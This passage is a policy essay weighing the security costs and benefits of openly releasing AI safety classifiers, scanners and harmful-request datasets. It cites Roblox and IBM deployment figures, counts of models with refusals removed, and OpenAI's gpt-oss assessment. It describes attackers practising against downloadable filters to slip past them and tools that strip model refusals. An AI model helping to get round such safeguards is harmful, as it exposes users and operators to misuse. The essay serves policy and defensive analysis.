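The best evidence would be a count of harmful answers from a deployed system before and after the operator switched on an open filter. Very little such evidence is public. IBM and Roblox have published figures from tools in daily use, but neither company's figures include this comparison.

IBM says that OneShield has run inside the company since late 2023 and typically handles thousands of requests a day, but it doesn't report how many harmful answers OneShield has prevented. For InstructLab, IBM reports that a OneShield bot checked more than 1,200 contributions for private information, abuse and other violations. The bot held suspicious contributions until someone on a ten-person team had reviewed them. The team confirmed violations in 8.25% of all contributions, or about 100.

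Those 100 contributions did contain something the project didn't want, but the team had to check every contribution anyway and might have found many of the same problems without the bot. DeLuca and colleagues say the bot significantly reduced manual work, but they don't give the hours before and after. OneShield is also IBM's own system, so this doesn't test what happens when an outside developer downloads an open tool.

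The online gaming platform Roblox has a much larger system, Sentinel, which looks for early signs of child endangerment, such as grooming, across long chat histories. When it announced Sentinel's release, Roblox (2025) said that in the first half of 2025 the tool had helped its staff submit about 1,200 reports of potential child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

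Sentinel checks chat between people, not AI output, but its developers faced an extreme version of the base-rate problem. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources Sentinel AI to detect harmful chat messages*, it scans more than six billion messages a day. That comes to roughly 900 million messages for each report. If a filter judged each message separately and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 6,000 false alarms a day.

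Ordinary classifiers perform poorly here because they have so few harmful examples to learn from. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) explains that Sentinel uses contrastive learning, which trains a model on how examples resemble or differ from one another and works better when harmful examples are rare. Looking at a pattern over many messages also helps, since a single friendly message rarely reveals anything.

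The 1,200 reports suggest that Sentinel finds cases worth a human investigation, but they don't show how many children it protected. Users might have complained about some of the cases anyway, and nobody knows how many Sentinel missed. S&P Global reports that Roblox's algorithms flag 75% of what the company sends to NCMEC before any user complains. That figure covers all of Roblox's algorithms, not only Sentinel, and excludes cases that neither the software nor a user noticed.

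Roblox also had a reason to publicise the number. It released the system while facing lawsuits that accused it of failing to protect children, according to The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025). One lawsuit, filed in Iowa the month before the release, alleged that a 13-year-old girl had met an adult predator on the platform.

The number of reports can also rise without any child being safer. Roblox (2026), writing to US Senator Chuck Grassley about its reports to NCMEC, described changes it had made after feedback from NCMEC, including labels that help staff quickly identify particular kinds of abuse. In a later supplement, Roblox said it had also changed its reporting threshold to reduce the "noise" of reports that nobody could act on. That change may not have involved Sentinel, but a later fall in reports could be an improvement, and readers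 could not tell this from the total alone.

A company that runs a chatbot could produce much better evidence at moderate cost. In a randomly chosen share of conversations, it could have the filter record its verdict without blocking anything, then compare the answers users received with those in the other conversations. It would have to exclude the most dangerous subjects so that the study didn't give anyone instructions for a weapon. Reviewers would also need to read many conversations the filter passed. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten. To reduce the reading, the company could sample more heavily from conversations that a second classifier flags and adjust the totals afterwards.

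## How much openness adds to what attackers can already do

A company that ran such an experiment would learn how much harm its filter prevents, but not whether to let everyone download it. That depends on how much openness adds to what attackers can already do. If the smuggling gang would have got past the asylum chatbot's filter anyway, publishing the filter does the charity no harm. If the gang succeeds only because it could practise on a copy, publishing has done harm, which must be weighed against the benefit to other operators.

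### When disclosure helps defenders

Programmers tend to think that hiding how a system works adds little security, because people who can see a flaw can fix it, while armies think secrecy saves lives. In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to explain how both could be right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his model has two variables: how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the flaw. Combining them gives four cases, shown here with simple examples.

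| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: a bug that any programmer can fix | Public domain: facts anyone can look up |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a warning that many police forces need but criminals could use | Military: the location of a minefield |

Swire thought secrecy worked best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield may not get a second try, but a hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn something each time. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that anyone with a copy of a program can attack it as often as they like. Swire replied that an attacker may not have continuous access to software running on someone else's system (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Aitel's point holds for a classifier that attackers have downloaded,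 while Swire's holds for a closed one, whose owner can limit the number of attempts.

Swire's model doesn't produce a numerical answer. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that the model only ranks its variables as high or low. In a comment on the blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to install a fix. Small operators who need a free filter are in that position, but OpenAI can improve its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, and install it in its own products without telling outsiders. On his reasoning, OpenAI could sensibly publish gpt-oss-safeguard and keep Safety Reasoner private.

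Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extended this kind of analysis to AI research. They argue that a publication adds little to the danger if attackers would have worked out its contents themselves or heard them from other attackers, or if they can't understand or apply them. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain most if a good fix exists and is easy to spread.

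Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. In 2019 researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they also trained the detector on many of these remaining articles. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

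They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't simply stop recognising each other by voice. Publishing a safety classifier doesn't give criminals a new way to imitate anybody, so this reason applies poorly to classifiers, and the Grover result is more relevant.

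### A classifier, a testing tool and a dataset

A downloadable classifier can help both attackers and defenders a great deal, which Swire calls information sharing. The charity couldn't have trained its own filter. Among attackers, a copy mainly helps people who can run an automated search against it but couldn't build a substitute to practise on. A teenager with a jailbreak from a forum wouldn't know how to use the copy, and an expert might not need it. The middle group has probably shrunk as companies have published more classifiers, at least for attacks that carry over from one classifier to another.

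How much a testing tool helps attackers depends largely on how new its attacks are. Most of the probes in free scanners use techniques that attackers can already look up, so publishing them adds little to what an expert knows. But Shevlane and Dafoe note that ready-made code can let people with very little skill carry out an attack. The benefit to defenders depends on whether someone can act on the results. If a probe gets the asylum chatbot to reveal an address, the charity's programmer can't retrain the model, but she can remove its access to other people's files.

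Attackers have long used security-testing programs such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. These cases don't show how many break-ins would have failed without the program, because the attackers might have written or bought something similar.

Research on software flaws comes closer to measuring the effect of publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws that went through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Attackers therefore don't always learn about flaws as quickly on their own. This is a good reason to withhold a new attack on chatbots until developers have had time to respond, but a much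 weaker reason to withdraw a scanner full of old attacks. The finding also doesn't count the attacks that defenders prevented because they had the information.

A dataset of harmful requests is less useful to the gang than either of the other tools because it can't get a message past a filter or open a file. It is more useful to someone removing a model's refusals, who can use it to check progress. The risk is greater if the dataset includes full answers, which can also serve as training material.

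Publishing test questions can also make a benchmark less reliable because developers may train their classifiers on them. This may have happened with the public prompts in Young's study. Benchmark owners therefore have a reason to keep some questions private even if attackers have no interest in them.

### Models with their refusals removed

Thousands of published models will answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse. Four sources have counted them on Hugging Face, using different methods. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition and infers from each model's ancestry and training data whether it has safeguards. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) relies on a keyword search, and NPR's *These AI models are free, private,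 and will never say 'no'* counts models altered with one technique for removing refusals.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original models with refusals removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
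| Sokhansanj | By September 2025 | Pages matching terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models made with one technique | Over 6,000 |

These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. About three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' total are compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers. The total also includes models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral 7B, with almost 20 million downloads. People can download such a model for ordinary reasons.

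Removing a model's safeguards usually works. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, versus 19.2% for unmodified models. The exact figure needs some care because 10a Labs quotes 74.1% from an earlier version of the paper, and Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page notice about the article three months after it appeared.

10a Labs counts only models whose weights someone has changed, and changing weights doesn't require a safety tool. Apart from compressing models, the developers in Lin and colleagues' study mostly trained them on new data (1,620 models), merged them with others (744) or edited the weights directly (548). Many used general-purpose software, such as a free merging toolkit that accounts for 538 of the merged models.

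Some of the training data could have come from safety datasets. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content and traced the origin of at most 111. Language models generated 55 of these, another 28 came from websites such as Reddit, and 28 were combinations or parts of older harmful datasets. Lin and colleagues don't list safety benchmarks as a separate source, but at least 287 datasets are of unknown origin, and some of those could contain benchmark questions.

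The clearest link between openness and what attackers can do is through published research on how models refuse requests. The technique in NPR's count came from that research, and a free program automated it in late 2025. 10a Labs found about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It produced a little over half of the new models both in its first month and in early 2026. If its share was about 54% throughout, other methods still produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier total. Even so, the program is good evidence for the critics' claim that attackers can use safety knowledge for their own ends. But that evidence concerns research into models' internals, and keeping filters closed wouldn't have stopped the program.

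More models don't necessarily mean more misuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 public programs on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It used a language model to classify 411 of them as explicitly malicious, and nobody checked the classifications by hand. The number of new programs began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before the removal program came out. 10a Labs links this rise to Ollama, which had made the models easier to run.

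Much less information is available about what people do with these models, because they run on private computers. NPR cites individual posts, including one in a pro-ISIS chat room whose writer claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved such models.

Criminals have also used closed models. *Malla* (2024) reports that a service called DarkGPT ran on Davinci-003, an OpenAI model whose weights were never public. That model was better at producing malicious code and phishing emails than the two open models in the comparison. An attacker who couldn't get an open model might have switched to a closed one, so the counts above don't measure how much harm open weights have added.

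### OpenAI's assessment of its own release

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, the pair of models from which it built gpt-oss-safeguard. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI considered before the release. The first was whether malicious people could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

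To find out, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in those fields, and did not release it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this version performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High". It might add a small amount of biological capability compared with other open models, but the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the other open models the same training.

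The safety classifiers followed in October. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that OpenAI trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and concludes that the earlier worst-case estimates apply to them too. This conclusion is reasonable for the risks OpenAI had tested. Anyone looking for help with biology could already download gpt-oss, and further training to label content is unlikely to make it more capable in biology.

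But the estimates don't cover David Krueger's objection that attackers could use the classifiers to find ways past safeguards. Even if a model contains no more information about biology than its predecessor, it can resemble a deployed filter more closely, so attackers can use it to practise getting past that filter.

People also disagree about what a release should be compared with. OpenAI gave weight to the fact that other open models were already about as capable. Shevlane and Dafoe think a developer should disregard what others have published or soon will, and ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. If ten companies each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though the ten releases together may have added a lot.

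The same reasoning applies to classifiers, because each new one gives attackers only a little more to practise on. However, if the whole field kept its classifiers closed, small operators would also lose access to free filters. The effect on safety would depend on how many of them could afford a replacement.

### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers can help compare the gain and loss from open release. Suppose deployed systems receive 100,000 harmful requests, 95,000 of them casual and 5,000 from determined attackers. If the filter stays closed, 40% of the systems have one, and it stops 70% of casual requests and 20% of determined ones. Open release raises the share of systems with a filter to 60%, but determined attackers practise on the public copy until it stops none of their requests. For simplicity, assume that every unblocked request succeeds.

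| | Closed | Open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful casual requests | 68,400 | 55,100 | −13,300 |
| Successful determined requests | 4,600 | 5,000 | +400 |

Release prevents 13,300 casual successes and adds 400 determined ones. It therefore does net harm only if a determined success is, on average, more than about 33 times as harmful as a casual one (13,300 / 400). In general, the break-even ratio is

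C × c × (a₁ − a₀) / (D × d × a₀)

where C and D are the numbers of casual and determined requests, c and d are the shares that the closed filter stops, and a₀ and a₁ are the shares of systems with a filter before and after release. The formula assumes that the open filter still stops the same share of casual requests and no determined ones.

Whether 33 is a high ratio depends on the product. At the asylum charity, a successful casual attempt might produce an offensive joke, while a successful determined one might give a gang hundreds of addresses, which is surely more than 33 times as bad. On a homework site for teenagers, the casual requests might include questions about self-harm, and a determined attacker might find little to steal.

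The result depends heavily on how many systems gain a filter, which is the only assumption the next table changes. Successful attacks by determined attackers rise by 400 in every row, because the filter no longer stops any of them.

| Systems with a filter after release | Casual successes prevented | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1,330 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6,650 | 17 |
| 60% | 13,300 | 33 |
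| 80% | 26,600 | 67 |

Attackers can practise on a published filter even if hardly anyone installs it, in which case it protects few additional people. If a popular host turns the same filter on by default, the benefit can be twenty times as large without helping attackers any more. Publishers who release a classifier and leave adoption to chance therefore accept the same risk for less protection.

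The loss could also be smaller or larger than the example assumes. If closed filters stopped only 5% of determined requests, as Robert Trager's unpublished result roughly suggests, release would add 100 determined successes instead of 400, and the break-even ratio would rise to 133. The loss would be larger if skilled attackers posted their methods for others to copy. With 60% of systems protected, the open filter has to stop at least 47% of casual requests to match the closed one (0.4 × 0.7 / 0.6). Below that, release makes both casual and determined misuse more common.

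Researchers have measured only some of these inputs, and not under these conditions. They have tested detection rates on collections of prompts. Kang and colleagues also measured how often deliberately altered messages got past leading filters, but didn't compare attackers who had a copy of the filter with those who didn't. The surveys of developers don't give the share of systems with a filter or how much an open release changes it. The split between casual and determined requests is a guess, and comparing the two kinds of harm requires a moral judgement as well as data.

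The example also leaves out wrongful blocking. If releasing the tools leads another 20% of systems to add filters, those filters will block some harmless questions from honest users.

### Between open and closed

A publisher can release only part of a tool, or limit who gets it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code is most useful to people with less skill, while weights are most useful to those who can't afford to train a model.

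Publishing a safety classifier's code without its weights would deny the gang a private copy, but the charity couldn't run the filter either. The publisher could instead offer the classifier as a free online service, which would let it limit repeated attempts and improve the filter for everyone at once. But the charity would have to send asylum seekers' messages to an outside company and would lose the filter if the company closed the service, so this arrangement is better suited to a shop that handles questions about blenders.

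Limiting access to vetted users has worked for short periods. Grover's developers published their code, and researchers could get the larger versions' weights by email until the team released them openly several months later. Vetted access could suit a set of detailed questions about dangerous viruses, which a few dozen laboratories need for testing but small operators such as charities do not. It would work badly for a general filter, because thousands of small operators would have to prove who they are, and one careless recipient could put the weights online.

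A leak of that kind would be hard to reverse. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of the models remained elsewhere.

A delay is useful if defenders can do something with the time. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages during 2019 and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University recreated the model and published it, partly to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the common wait of a month or so before disclosing software flaws.

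Waiting a month to publish a new attack in a testing tool could give developers enough time to add a check or restrict what an agent may do. Delaying a classifier would allow no comparable repair. Operators would go without the filter in the meantime, and attackers could start practising against it on the day it came out. Giving operators a head start would help more if the publisher were replacing an old filter, because operators could install the new one before attackers had a copy.

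The remaining option is to publish the tool and let each operator keep its settings private. Even supporters of open design keep passwords and safe combinations secret, and Swire makes the same exception. A private threshold gives little protection, because it is a single number and a message that the public copy rates as very safe will pass at almost any setting. A privately worded policy is harder to guess, and so is an undisclosed second filter built on a different model. The charity can adopt either without asking the publisher, though an operator with only one programmer may well use a ready-made policy instead.
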